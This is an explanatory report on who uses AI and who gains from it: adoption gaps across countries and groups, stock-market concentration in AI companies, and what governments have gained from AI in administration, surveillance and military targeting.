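Average AI use in the 37 countries the OECD studied rose from 18 percent of the population in January 2025 to 28 percent a year later. Rates in Japan and Türkiye more than doubled, and Singapore's went from 36 to 63 percent. These figures support the finding of rapid growth, but they can't show whether poor countries are falling behind, because nearly all of these countries are rich or middle-income.

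People in rich countries use Claude more. Anthropic's usage index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age people, so a country with 1 percent of the people and 2 percent of the use scores 2. In September 2025, Singapore scored 4.6, Canada 2.9, India 0.27 and Nigeria 0.2. The June 2026 edition, reported in El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*, has Australia first at 6.40, Brazil at 0.96 and Haiti at 0.14. Anthropic changed how it samples conversations between the two editions, so Singapore's increase from 4.6 to 5.8 may not reflect growth in use.

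Anthropic found in the 2025 data that a country with 1 percent higher income per person had 0.7 percent higher Claude use per person. At that rate, a country ten times as rich as another would use Claude about five times as much per person. Strauss (2026) reanalysed Anthropic's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that income did not predict use among middle-income countries, where much of the world's population lives. Both results can be true, because a gap in use between poor and rich countries can produce an overall upward trend even if use does not rise with income among the countries in between.

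Claude use became slightly more uneven between countries in the winter of 2025–2026. Anthropic (2026) added up every country's use per person and found that the top twenty countries accounted for 48 percent of the total in February, up from 45 percent in its previous report. The sum doesn't weight countries by population, so 48 percent is not the top twenty's share of all Claude use. India ranks second in total use despite its low use per person (Anthropic, 2026).

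AI use became more even across American states between August 2025 and February 2026. The five states with the highest use per person accounted for 24 percent of the states' combined total in February, down from 30 percent in August. Anthropic predicted in January that the states would reach equal use within two to five years, but by March it had raised its estimate to five to nine years because convergence had slowed.

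ChatGPT seems to have spread more evenly. *How People Use ChatGPT*, a September 2025 study of OpenAI's own records up to July of that year, found that use was growing faster in lower-income countries than in rich ones. The research team included OpenAI's chief economist, Aaron Chatterji, and the Harvard economist David Deming. Microsoft's data show no such catching up, but they cover a later period and many more products. Together, the two sources suggest that the free version of ChatGPT was reaching poorer countries quickly, while AI use as a whole was not becoming more equal between countries.

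### Gender, age, education and income

The OpenAI study is also the best evidence that the early gender gap among ChatGPT users closed. The researchers compared users' first names with lists of typically masculine and feminine names. In the first months after ChatGPT's release, about 80 percent of the active users they could classify had typically masculine names. By the middle of 2025, slightly more than half had typically feminine names. The method excludes names that both sexes use, and it counts users without measuring how much each one uses ChatGPT.

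In the OECD's study, men still used chatbot websites at a slightly higher rate than women, and the gap narrowed in 2025 and widened again in 2026. Men's rate was nearly twice women's in South Korea, while women's was higher in Singapore, Ireland and Mexico. Claude's users may be much more male. Women made up only 12 percent of the roughly 9,700 people whose survey answers Anthropic (2026) linked to their Claude use in May and June, although that sample was not representative. Compared with men in the same occupations, women did a smaller share of their sessions in Claude Code and spent more active time in ordinary chat.

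Use differs much more by age. In February 2026, more than half of people aged 25 to 34 in OECD countries used chatbots, compared with about 8 percent of those aged 65 and over. People aged 35 and over still account for much of the growth, and their share of visitors rose from 38 to 48 percent in two years.

In early 2025, a Pew Research Center survey of 5,123 American adults found that about half of those with a bachelor's degree had ever used ChatGPT, compared with 18 percent of those who had not gone beyond high school. The share of all adults who had used it rose from 34 percent in that survey to 44 percent a year later. Even if the whole increase had come from people without degrees, it would probably not have closed the gap of more than 30 points, because most American adults have no degree and the increase would have been spread across all of them.

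In the OpenAI study, more educated users also sent a larger share of their messages for work, 48 percent among those with postgraduate education compared with 37 percent among those without a bachelor's degree.

Evidence on income is thinner, partly because surveys often ask for it only in broad bands. The economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard avoided that problem by linking survey answers to Danish government earnings records. Between late 2023 and early 2024, they surveyed 18,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations exposed to AI. The workers who used ChatGPT had already earned slightly more than their colleagues before it came out, even after the researchers accounted for the tasks they did. Women were 16 percentage points less likely than men to have used it for work. ChatGPT's users were still mostly men at the time, so the gender result may be out of date.

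### Occupations

Programmers account for far more Claude use than any other occupation. Tasks typical of computing and mathematical jobs made up 35 percent of conversations on Claude's website in February 2026, though those jobs are about 4 percent of American employment. Drivers, cooks and construction workers are underrepresented in both Claude sessions and Anthropic's survey.

But the figure describes tasks, not the people who do them. Managers made up 23 percent of Anthropic's survey respondents, while management tasks were only 4 percent of sessions. Many managers were evidently using Claude to write documents or code. Claude also appeals to programmers more than its rivals do. In the OpenAI study, only about 4 percent of ChatGPT messages concerned programming. The occupational pattern of AI use as a whole lies between Claude's and ChatGPT's, probably nearer to ChatGPT's if every user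 counts equally.

People used Claude's website for a wider range of tasks in February 2026 than in November 2025. The ten most common tasks fell from 24 to 19 percent of conversations. Personal use rose from 35 to 42 percent, as new users asked about sports results, products and home repairs. The average American wage for the kind of work people brought to Claude fell from $49.30 an hour to $47.90.

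Meanwhile, programming was moving to Anthropic's API. Since August 2025, the share of computing tasks had fallen by 18 percent on the website and risen by 14 percent in the API, where the ten most common tasks grew from 28 to 33 percent of traffic. AI use was therefore spreading beyond software among people who chat with Claude, but not in the automated work that companies run on it. The API figures need some caution because Claude Code breaks one programming job into many small requests, each counted separately.

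### Light and heavy use

Most AI users don't pay for it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that about 5 percent of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users had a paid subscription. Paid plans usually have higher limits and stronger models, so surveys that count free and paid users alike can miss differences in what their tools can do. Among paying users of Claude's website, 55 percent of computing tasks ran on Opus, then the strongest class of model available, compared with 45 percent of educational tasks.

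Spending is far more unequal than adoption. The 11,900 largest customers in Anthropic's accounts paid an average of about $2.2 million in the year to September 2026, while the other 40 million or so averaged about $230. This is partly because one large customer may be paying for thousands of employees.

Some people try AI and then stop. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that more than 1.2 billion people had used AI tools within three years of their arrival. In the first half of 2025, an estimated 15.1 percent of working-age people, or about 800 million, used one. If both estimates are right, up to a third of those who had ever tried AI did not use it in that half-year.

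Token counts roughly measure how much computing each person's work uses. Anthropic matched work conversations from spring 2026 to the occupations that usually do such tasks. Conversations matched to the best-paid third used 2.07 times as many tokens as those matched to the worst-paid third, almost entirely because people exchanged 1.53 times as many messages with Claude and Claude wrote 1.34 times as much in each reply. There are big exceptions. For example, pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, but conversations about their tasks used about a twentieth as many tokens.

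Token use varies even more with what people make. A conversation that produced an app used more than three times as many tokens as the median work conversation, while a typical explanation used about a fifth as many. Access to AI can therefore become more equal while consumption becomes less equal.

In this invented example, there are two groups of 1,000 workers, one well paid and one badly paid. In the first year, 400 of the well-paid workers and 100 of the badly paid ones use AI, each for one explanation a day. In the second year, each group gains 200 users, but 200 of the well-paid users now build one app a day instead. The table shows each group's daily token use, in multiples of the tokens used in a median conversation. An app uses 3 times as many tokens as a median conversation, and an explanation uses 0.2 times as many.

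| | Well paid | Badly paid | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users, first year | 400 | 100 | 4.0 |
| Tokens, first year | 80 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Users, second year | 600 | 300 | 2.0 |
| Tokens, second year | 680 | 60 | 11.3 |

The ratio of users halves, but the ratio of tokens nearly triples. If a tenth of the low-paid users also built apps, their total would rise to 144 and the ratio would be 4.7, still higher than in the first year. The gap in tokens is the gap in users multiplied by the gap in tokens per user, so token use becomes more unequal whenever the gap in tokens per user grows faster than the gap in users shrinks. The adoption rates here are made up, and Anthropic has not published token use per person by income over time, but the movement of programming from chat to automated tools is the kind of change that would produce this result.

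People who use more tokens do not always benefit more, since a short explanation of a medical letter may be worth more to someone than an app. Experience may be a better guide to who benefits. People who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about five percentage points more likely than newer users to have a successful conversation, as judged by Claude. The difference was about three points when Anthropic compared people doing the same kind of task, and four when it also accounted for their country, model and type of use. Users may improve with practice, which would give early users a lasting advantage. But people who found Claude useless would have left before Anthropic took its sample, and that alone would make long-term users look more skilled.

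When people have the same access to AI, studies have mostly found that weaker performers gain the most, at least on well-defined tasks. In 2023, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang of MIT gave writing assignments to 453 college-educated professionals and let a random half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40 percent less time and produced work that graders rated 18 percent better, and the gap between strong and weak writers narrowed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied the gradual introduction of an AI assistant among 5,172 customer-support agents, which was not a randomised trial. Agents resolved 15 percent more problems an hour on average, with large gains for novices and almost none for the best. Open-ended work can give the opposite result. When Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave a random group of Kenyan business owners an AI adviser, those who had been doing well before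 the trial improved their results by about 15 percent, while those who had been struggling did about 8 percent worse. The owners had to judge which advice to follow. All three studies used models from 2023 or earlier, and none tested the AI agents that now carry out much of the heaviest use.

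## Where have the profits and stock-market gains gone?

In the three years after ChatGPT's release, companies linked to AI accounted for roughly 70 to 80 percent of the rise in the S&P 500, which tracks about 500 large American companies weighted by market value. The AI-linked companies made up about half of the index's value in October 2026. Sellers of chips, memory and computing have earned most of the profits so far, while the model developers' profits are much less certain. Users have also gained, often without paying, but share prices don't include their gains.

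### The ten largest companies

Barchart's *The S&P 500's Price Is Getting Better Every Week* puts the ten largest companies at 19 percent of the index in 2015 and 27 percent in 2020. The share was closer to 23 percent at the start of 2020, before the pandemic sent investors towards the biggest technology companies. It had fallen to about 25 percent by ChatGPT's release in November 2022 because technology shares dropped sharply that year. It reached 39 percent in early November 2026, according to finanzen.at's *These 6 Stocks Make Up a Big Share of the S&P 500* (2026).

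Some lists give a slightly lower figure. Thousandaire's *Nvidia Fallout* (2026) reports that the top ten holdings of the largest S&P 500 fund made up 37.08 percent of it on 10 November, but those holdings are only nine companies because the fund lists Alphabet's two share classes separately. Adding Tesla, the next largest at about 1.6 percent, brings the total to 38.7 percent.

The top ten companies' share of the index rose between 2015 and 2020, before ChatGPT was released, and AI doesn't explain all of the later rise. Nvidia, Microsoft, Apple, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together made up 30.2 percent of the index in October 2024 and 30.8 percent two years later. Most of the increase in the top ten's share over those two years came from Broadcom, Tesla and Eli Lilly. Broadcom sells AI chips, but Eli Lilly grew mainly because of its weight-loss drugs.

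The American market has been more concentrated in the past. S&P Global's *In the shadows of giants* found that the ten largest companies of 1965 made up almost half of the index. Three later entered bankruptcy proceedings, and all shrank to much smaller shares. The United States is also less concentrated than most other markets J.P. Morgan compared, with only India and Japan lower, according to The Decoder's *J.P. Morgan sees a pile of red flags in the AI market*.

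### How much of the gain AI explains

Analysts define AI-linked companies differently. *Smothering Heights* (Cembalest, 2026), a J.P. Morgan outlook, lists 42: 28 technology companies, including Apple, Tesla and Uber as well as Nvidia and Microsoft, eight electricity companies, and six that make or install electrical and cooling equipment. *The S&P 500 Increasingly Looks Like Two Stock Markets* (Bianco, 2026) uses the same three groups but puts 29, eight and four companies in them. Goldman Sachs offers clients a version of the S&P 500 without AI stocks, described in *Goldman Sachs Launches AI-Free Index* (Slashdot, 2026). *Weekly Market Update* (Goelzer, 2026) counts only an "AI Big 10".

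| Source | AI-linked companies | Date | Share of index value | Share of index's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cembalest | 42 | December 2025 | about 53% (implied) | 78% since November 2022 |
| Slashdot, on Goldman's index | Goldman's own list | February 2026 | about 45% | about 69% over three years (implied) |
| Goelzer | 10 | June 2026 | about 39% | – |
| Bianco | 41 | October 2026 | 48.7% | – |

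Cembalest reports that AI-linked shares rose 190 percent and the rest of the index 26 percent. At those rates, the AI group could have supplied 78 percent of the total gain only if it began at about a third of the index. If the whole index was worth 100 at ChatGPT's release, the AI group grew from 33 to 96 and the other companies from 67 to 84, which brings the AI group to 53 percent of the index. The same method applied to Goldman's figures (the full index up 76 percent in three years and the index without AI up 32 percent) gives AI companies a starting share of about 27 percent.

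These companies already made up a quarter to a third of the index before most people had used a chatbot. EconoFact's *Have AI-related companies driven stock gains since the launch of ChatGPT?* (2026) concludes that AI stocks were a key driver of the gains but that their exact contribution is hard to measure. One reason is that technology shares were near a low when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, so any calculation that starts there counts the recovery as an AI gain. Meta, for example, had lost about two-thirds of its value in a year.

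The lists also exaggerate AI's part. Analysts drew them up after the rise, when they knew which companies had done well. Apple earns most of its money from phones and Uber from taxi rides and deliveries, yet the lists count all of their gains as AI gains. Goldman's comparison shows that an investor without AI stocks would have earned less than half as much. It doesn't show that the index would have risen only 32 percent if nobody had invented ChatGPT, because Microsoft and Amazon would still have grown and investors would have put their money somewhere.

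The gains spread to more companies in 2026, but mostly within AI. Richmond (2026), in *JPMorgan Strategist*, reported in August that the "Magnificent Seven" (the six technology companies above plus Tesla) had barely risen that year, although the market kept reaching new highs. *The 15 Stocks Driving the S&P 500's Gain in 2026* (2026) found that nearly all the main contributors supplied AI infrastructure, and that Alphabet had provided more than a fifth of the index's 5.7 percent return.

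Earnings tell a similar story, with more variation. Cembalest attributes 66 percent of the index's earnings growth since November 2022 to the 42 companies, while an earlier J.P. Morgan report, from September 2025, had said 80 percent. In the first quarter of 2026 the Magnificent Seven's earnings per share grew about 60 percent and the whole index's more than 27 percent, according to MUFG (2026). But in the third quarter of 2025 the seven had supplied only 4.1 percentage points of the index's growth and the other companies 9.4, according to BNY's *Are earnings broadening beyond the magnificent 7?*

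Investors were paying for future profits as well as current ones. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the top ten companies had 34 percent of the index's profits and 41 percent of its value. Investors therefore paid about 35 percent more for a dollar of profit at the top ten than at the other companies.

### Who earns the profits

Nvidia has made so much money from accelerators that in autumn 2026 it announced plans to buy back another $150 billion of its own shares. This took its total authorisation to $235 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *S&P 500 concentration hits record*. Buybacks return cash to shareholders, but an authorisation doesn't oblige a company to spend the money. Nvidia's lead in accelerators is shrinking. J.P. Morgan estimates, according to The Decoder, that its share of the market will fall from 85 percent in 2023 to 75 percent in 2026, and that the cloud companies'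 own chips cost 30 to 40 percent less to run.

Makers of memory chips, including DRAM, the main type of computer memory, have done unexpectedly well. Between March and August 2026, analysts raised their forecasts of Micron's DRAM revenue for its 2027 financial year by 50 percent, and their forecasts of its DRAM gross profit by more, according to S&P Global (2026). Micron's shares still cost about six times its forecast 2027 earnings, which is very low for a company growing so quickly. This suggests that investors expect memory prices to fall again, as they have after earlier shortages.

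The cloud companies report large profits but have less and less cash left over. If a company spends $50 billion on servers that last five years, it pays the $50 billion now but counts only $10 billion a year as a cost. With $40 billion coming in from its operations, it would report a profit of about $30 billion before tax while its cash fell by $10 billion. In July 2026, Alphabet reported its first quarter of negative free cash flow (cash from operations minus capital spending) since it went public, according to Chase.

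Goldman Sachs estimated in January 2026 that the big technology companies would need more than $1 trillion in annual profit to keep the returns their investors were used to (Fortune, 2026). Analysts expected them to earn $450 billion in 2026. Ben Snider of Goldman thought it increasingly unlikely that all of the market's leaders would earn enough. These companies have since raised their spending plans.

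Model developers have the fastest-growing sales but are the least certain to earn lasting profits. Anthropic spends more than half of its revenue on computing, and OpenAI has covered its losses with investors' money. J.P. Morgan said in mid-2026 that the future profitability of both was unclear, partly because customers were moving some tasks to cheaper models.

### Valuations and circular deals

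Anthropic's shares opened at $111.50 after its public offering, which valued the company at more than $2 trillion, or about 30 times its third-quarter run rate. The Tech Portal reported that the shares later lost part of their gain. Anyone can now sell at the market price, so it is a better guide to the company's value than a private valuation.

A private company's valuation is the price of a newly sold share multiplied by the total number of shares. If an investor pays $20 billion for 2 percent of a lab, the press will report a $1 trillion valuation, although only $20 billion has changed hands. New investors often get protections that existing shareholders lack, such as being repaid first if the company fails. These protections make their shares worth more than the others, so applying their price to every share overstates the company's value.

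Deals between chip makers, cloud companies and labs can raise several valuations at once. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a lab, and the lab spends it all on chips that cost $3 billion to make. The chip maker reports $7 billion of gross profit and still owns its stake in the lab, but its cash has fallen by $3 billion. The profit was real if the lab later finds enough customers to make the stake valuable, but if the lab fails, the chip maker has given away chips that cost $3 billion to make.

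Stakes in labs can also raise reported profits directly, because accounting rules let a company record a gain when a new funding round raises the value of its stake. Amazon's results for the third quarter of 2025 included $9.5 billion of pre-tax gains on its stake in Anthropic. Profit growth figures for the Magnificent Seven may therefore include gains that did not come from sales.

Long-term contracts pass the risk to other companies. OpenAI committed to pay Oracle $60 billion a year for data centres Oracle had not yet built. Cembalest noted that this was more than OpenAI earned at the time. Oracle borrowed heavily to build them, and its shares fell about 35 percent in the last months of 2025.

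For these reasons, market values can overstate how concentrated AI will be in ten years. They are forecasts, and a disappointment at one large customer could lower several of them together. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation* reviews past investment booms and finds that early leaders lost their positions in nearly every one, although some industries then settled quickly on a single dominant firm. Goelzer reports that the top ten stocks' share fell by about half within five years of the dot-com peak. That probably refers to the leading technology stocks, since Barchart's figures show that the share of the ten largest companies of any kind fell only from 26 to 19 percent, and that this took until 2015.

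Cross-investment may make the concentration of ownership last longer than the lead of any one lab. If Anthropic takes customers from Gemini, Alphabet loses Gemini sales but gains as a shareholder in Anthropic.

### Who owns the shares

Many people own shares in AI companies, but ownership is very unequal. According to the Federal Reserve's household accounts, the richest tenth of American households have in recent years owned close to 90 percent of the shares and mutual funds that households hold, and the poorer half about 1 percent. Most of the gains from rising share prices therefore go to people who were already wealthy.

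Retirement accounts spread some of the gains further, though only to workers who have one. Thousandaire cites Vanguard figures showing that the average balance in a 401(k), the usual American workplace retirement account, was $167,970 at the end of 2025, while the median was $44,115. If both were entirely in an S&P 500 fund, the average account would have had about $62,000 in the nine largest companies in November 2026 and the median one about $16,000.

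Investors can also share in a company's gains without controlling it. Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have 52.7 percent of the votes at Alphabet, so all the index funds combined could not outvote them.

### What users receive, and Nordhaus's 2 percent

The benefit people get from a free chatbot doesn't appear in anyone's accounts. Economists call the difference between what a product is worth to its users and what they pay for it consumer surplus. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson estimated in 2025 that generative AI gave Americans $97 billion in consumer surplus in 2024. They offered people a choice between keeping AI tools for a month and taking a payment to go without. The average user wanted about $98, and Collis and Brynjolfsson multiplied that by 12 months and roughly 82 million users.

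That total depends on the method. People usually ask for more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and someone who lost only ChatGPT could switch to Gemini and lose very little. The estimate also leaves out the losses of illustrators and translators whose work went to the same tools. It still suggests that users gained a lot compared with what they paid, since most paid nothing.

The economist William Nordhaus found in 2004 that this had been the usual outcome of innovation. Using American data for 1948 to 2001, he estimated that innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the total value of their innovations and that nearly all the rest went to consumers through lower prices. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy* (2005), he extended the estimates to major industries and again found that innovators kept a tiny fraction.

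Innovators kept about 7 percent of the benefits at first, and that share shrank by about 20 percent a year as rivals copied them. If the benefits last indefinitely, the innovator's share of their present value is *ar*/(*r* + *d*), where *a* is the initial share, *d* is the rate at which it shrinks and *r* is the discount rate. With *a* at 7 percent and *d* at 20 percent, setting *r* at 9 percent gives the 2.2 percent.

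The formula's results vary widely across layers of AI. Rivals match leading models within months, so *d* for models is probably well above 20 percent. If a developer kept 10 percent of the benefits at first and lost half of its remaining share each year, it would end up with 1.5 percent of the benefits overall. If a sole supplier such as ASML kept 30 percent at first and lost only 5 percent of its remaining share each year, it would end up with 19 percent.

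Share prices also imply that AI companies will keep a larger share of the benefits than past innovators did. The big technology companies would need another $550 billion of profit a year to go from $450 billion to $1 trillion. If that were 7 percent of the benefits, AI would have to be worth nearly $8 trillion a year, about a quarter of US output. The benefits needed are lower than this because part of the extra profit would be an ordinary return on the money invested, which Nordhaus excludes. Still, many shareholders will lose money unless AI becomes valuable extremely quickly or its sellers keep an unusually large share of the benefits.

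Nordhaus's ratio is therefore a reasonable first guess for models but a poor one for chips. It is an average across the whole economy, and single industries can differ widely from it. Even a 2 percent share could make a few companies very rich if the total is large enough. The ratio also doesn't show how the other 98 percent is divided among users, and well-paid workers currently use AI much more than low-paid ones.

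## What power have governments gained from AI?

Governments have bought a great deal of AI since 2020, but few have shown that it lets them do things they could not do before. The strongest evidence of a gain in power comes from China, where cities whose police had bought more facial-recognition software had less unrest under conditions that usually produce it. The evidence from civil administration is mixed. Most claims about military AI come from armed forces that use it or companies that sell it.

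### From a purchase to a capability

Buying AI adds to state capacity only if officials use it, make different decisions because of it, and get better results. Suppose a city buys facial recognition software (procurement) and its police connect it to their cameras (deployment). Officers then stop people they would otherwise have missed (changed decisions), and burglaries fall compared with similar cities (a measured result). A project can stall at any stage. The software may never leave testing, or officers may stop more people without preventing any crime.

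Procurement law requires many governments to publish contracts, and some also list the AI systems they use, but few compare outcomes with and without a system. In most areas, counting contracts therefore overstates what governments have gained. Policing and war are partial exceptions, because secrecy there can also hide real gains.

### What American agencies use and spend

The United States publishes one of the most detailed lists of its government's AI uses. According to the CIO Council's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*, agencies must list their uses and publish the lists. The table's 2023 figure and higher 2024 figure are calculated from growth rates in Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026).

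| Inventory | Uses listed | Agencies listing uses |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | about 720 | 21 |
| 2024 | 1,757, later about 2,130 | – |
| 2025 | 3,611 | 41 |

Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the number of uses rose 105 percent in 2025, while Brookings reports 69 percent. The figures most likely differ because the 105 percent rise is measured from 1,757 uses, the count in the version of the 2024 list current in mid-December 2024, and agencies added more uses later. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives a higher number of participating agencies, 56, probably because some submitted a return with nothing to list.

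Some of the growth comes from better reporting. Asked whether agencies were using more AI or just listing more of it, Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop, "It's probably both and also NASA." NASA's listed uses rose from about 18 to 425, which accounts for 22 to 27 percent of the total increase, depending on which 2024 figure is used. An inventory entry can be a chatbot for a whole department or a tool for one laboratory, so the total doesn't measure how much work AI does.

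*Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a report by Congress's auditor, GAO, found that generative AI uses at the same 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, while their AI uses of all kinds rose from 571 to 1,110. In an earlier review, GAO had told 15 agencies to correct their AI inventories.

Many of these projects have not got past the second step. Brookings found that nearly 60 percent of those with a reported stage were still in a pilot or an earlier phase. In 2025, agencies also listed 445 "high-impact" uses, in which AI is the principal basis for decisions with serious consequences. More than 85 percent of those in operation lacked some of the required information about testing, monitoring or appeals. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether the systems have improved the decisions they influence.

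Government spending on AI is modest. By Stanford HAI's count, the United States spent about $20.4 billion between 2013 and 2024, of which $15.9 billion was grants, mainly from health and science agencies that fund research. Contracts and similar agreements, which are closer to purchases for the government's own use, came to $4.6 billion, and the Defense Department accounted for 73 percent of them. Contracts totaled $810 million in 2024, less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue a year later.

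European governments committed about $3.7 billion to AI contracts over the same period, including $1.6 billion in Britain. These figures aren't directly comparable with the American ones because European records often give a contract's maximum value instead of the amount paid. Both sets of figures probably leave out AI built into ordinary office software.

### Measured gains and failures in administration

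Britain's Government Digital Service gave Microsoft's Copilot assistant to 20,000 civil servants in the last three months of 2024. In June 2025 it reported that they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, a figure based on users' own estimates. If those estimates were right and all the time saved went into useful work, the gain would equal about 1,170 extra full-time staff.

The Department for Business and Trade ran a trial of 1,000 licences in the same months and also assessed the work itself. Users wrote summaries and emails a little faster. They made presentations faster but worse, and their data analysis in Excel was both slower and worse. Most users liked the assistant, but the department found no evidence that the time saved had made it more productive. Both trials could be accurate, since a person can save 20 minutes on emails and use them to correct a spreadsheet. Together they reach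 the third step, because officials did work differently, but neither found a gain in output.

Results are clearer in tax collection, because a successful decision produces a tax bill. In a 2022 trial covering nine French departments, tax officials used software to look for swimming pools in aerial photographs, then checked the pools against property records. The finance ministry reported more than 20,000 undeclared pools and about €10 million in extra tax. The US Treasury credited machine learning with helping it recover $1 billion from cheque fraud in the 2024 financial year. These are all official figures, and the Treasury did not publish what its older methods would have recovered, so the amount due to AI could be much smaller than $1 billion.

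When fraud is rare, a detection system can easily flag more honest claims than fraudulent ones. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 benefit claims are fraudulent, and a system catches 90 percent of the fraudulent claims but wrongly flags 5 percent of the honest ones. It flags 900 fraudulent claims and 4,950 honest ones, so about 85 percent of its flags are wrong. These errors waste some staff time if the agency investigates each flag before acting, but they harm thousands of people if it stops payments automatically.

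Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used an automated system that accused people of unemployment fraud with little human review. The state later re-examined about 22,000 of the system's findings and overturned 93 percent. The system followed fixed rules and was not modern AI, but acting automatically on modern AI's output carries a similar risk. The Dutch tax authority used a risk-scoring system for childcare benefits that treated not having Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. Officials wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents for repayment, and the government resigned over the affair in January 2021. In 2022, the Dutch Court of Audit examined nine government algorithms and found that six did not meet basic requirements.

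In these cases, governments gained power over individuals even though the systems failed at their purpose. A government that can send 20,000 accusations without hiring investigators has gained the ability to coerce people, whether or not it can also collect what they actually owe.

### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied whether AI helps an authoritarian government suppress unrest. They used news databases to identify 9,267 protests, public demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020. They also used a finance ministry database of nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, about 28,000 of which were between public security bodies, such as local police, and the country's 7,837 facial-recognition firms. They used software registrations and export records to track what those firms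 did next.

The first test was whether unrest led the police to buy more facial-recognition technology. The researchers compared each prefecture (a unit roughly the size of a large city and its surroundings) with itself over time, allowing for nationwide changes in each quarter. An increase in unrest of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely a quantity varies) was followed by an increase in purchases of about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. In the raw data, those increases equal about 18 incidents and roughly 0.7 contracts. Purchases rose only slightly before unrest, so the police seem to have been responding to it.

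A local boom could cause both unrest and spending, so the researchers also estimated the effect using unrest predicted from the weather. An algorithm chose the combinations of 18 weather measures and whether unrest was happening elsewhere in China that day that best predicted local unrest. Thunder, for example, matters more to local unrest on a day when people are protesting in other cities. After unrest predicted this way, purchases rose by 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The estimate depends partly on how the data are randomly split, and the median over the first 100 splits was 0.24. The effect is therefore probably closer to the 0.2 from the simple comparison than to the headline figure of 0.35 to 0.38.

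It is harder to tell whether the software then reduced unrest, because the police buy more of it where people protest. Beraja and colleagues therefore tested whether places where the police had already accumulated more facial recognition saw less unrest in response to weather that usually brings people out. The table, calculated from their estimates, gives the reduction in that response for each additional standard deviation of the variable in the first column.

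| What the prefecture had more of | Reduction in the weather's effect on unrest |
|---|---|
| Facial recognition bought by police | 25% |
| Police facial recognition combined with cameras | 62% |
| AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools | 5%, not distinguishable from zero |
| Past unrest | 1%, not distinguishable from zero |

Cameras alone had no detectable effect. The last two rows are checks on other explanations. If local governments that were well run or keen on technology had less unrest anyway, AI for hospitals should have shown a similar effect. If earlier crackdowns had frightened people, past unrest should have shown one too. Police forces that bought the software also hired fewer officers the following year, and a larger share of recruits worked at desks, which suggests that they used it.

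The 25 percent estimate is imprecise. The plausible range runs from almost nothing to about 50 percent, although the estimate is a little larger and firmer when the researchers account for population. The weather provided a natural experiment but the purchases did not, so some other difference between prefectures could still explain part of the result. Censorship could also affect the result, because a police force that got better at keeping protests out of the news would appear to be preventing them. The researchers found similar results for protests and for less sensitive incidents, which makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. They also caution that China's political stability does not rest mainly on AI.

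With those reservations, this is a rare case where the evidence covers both the contracts and their measured results. Government spending on repression also paid for products that the firms could sell elsewhere. Within two years of a first police contract issued after unrest, a firm had produced about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 49 percent, and many of these were for commercial customers. Such firms were also three times as likely to start exporting.

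### Exports and immigration enforcement

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025) found in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* that China exports far more surveillance AI than other countries do, and that autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to buy it, especially after unrest at home. The researchers found no such pattern in these countries' imports of American AI or of other advanced Chinese technology.

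Imports of Chinese surveillance AI coincided with a wider decline in the buyers' political institutions. This evidence is weaker than the Chinese study's, because a ruler who is already dismantling the courts may buy cameras at the same time. The trade data come largely from public reports of deals, so they show that governments bought the systems but give little information about how the police used them.

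In the United States, the newest large expansion of surveillance is in immigration enforcement. Brookings counted 86 AI uses that support law enforcement in the Department of Homeland Security's 2025 inventory, 36 percent of the department's total, and 170 at the Department of Justice. In April 2025, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the data company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system that helps officials choose whom to deport and track who has left. Two months later, the news site 404 Media reported that ICE officers had a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from a photograph of their face.

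The app has evidently changed decisions, since officers use it on the street to decide whom to question or hold. In January 2026, 404 Media reported that the app had given officers two different names for the same woman. There is no published error rate for its use in the field, and no count of the arrests that would not have happened without it. ICE's arrests rose in 2025, but the agency also had political orders to make more, and in July Congress gave it about $75 billion in extra funding. No one has yet separated the effect of the software from that of money and staff, so the evidence does not go beyond the third step.

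### Targeting, drones and general-purpose models

Armed forces already use AI, but evidence of how well it works is limited. The American armed forces' best-known system, Maven, began in 2017 as software for finding objects in drone video and now combines many kinds of data to propose targets. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University reported in 2024 that an American army corps using Maven had matched, with about 20 people, the targeting work that took some 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. That figure comes from the corps's own account of its exercises and measures how many targets the staff could process, not how many were correct. Officers from the same corps told Bloomberg that year that people recognised a tank correctly 84 percent of the time and Maven about 60 percent, falling below 30 percent in snow. Both accounts are plausible, because a headquarters could use such a system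 to sort thousands of images quickly while people check the results.

The main dispute over Israel's use of AI for targeting in Gaza is how carefully people checked the targets. In April 2024 the magazine +972, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a target, although the army knew about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong. The Israeli military said it had no system that identifies militants and that Lavender was a database for cross-checking intelligence. If the officers' account is right, AI changed the scale of the bombing, but no outside body has been able to check either account against the records.

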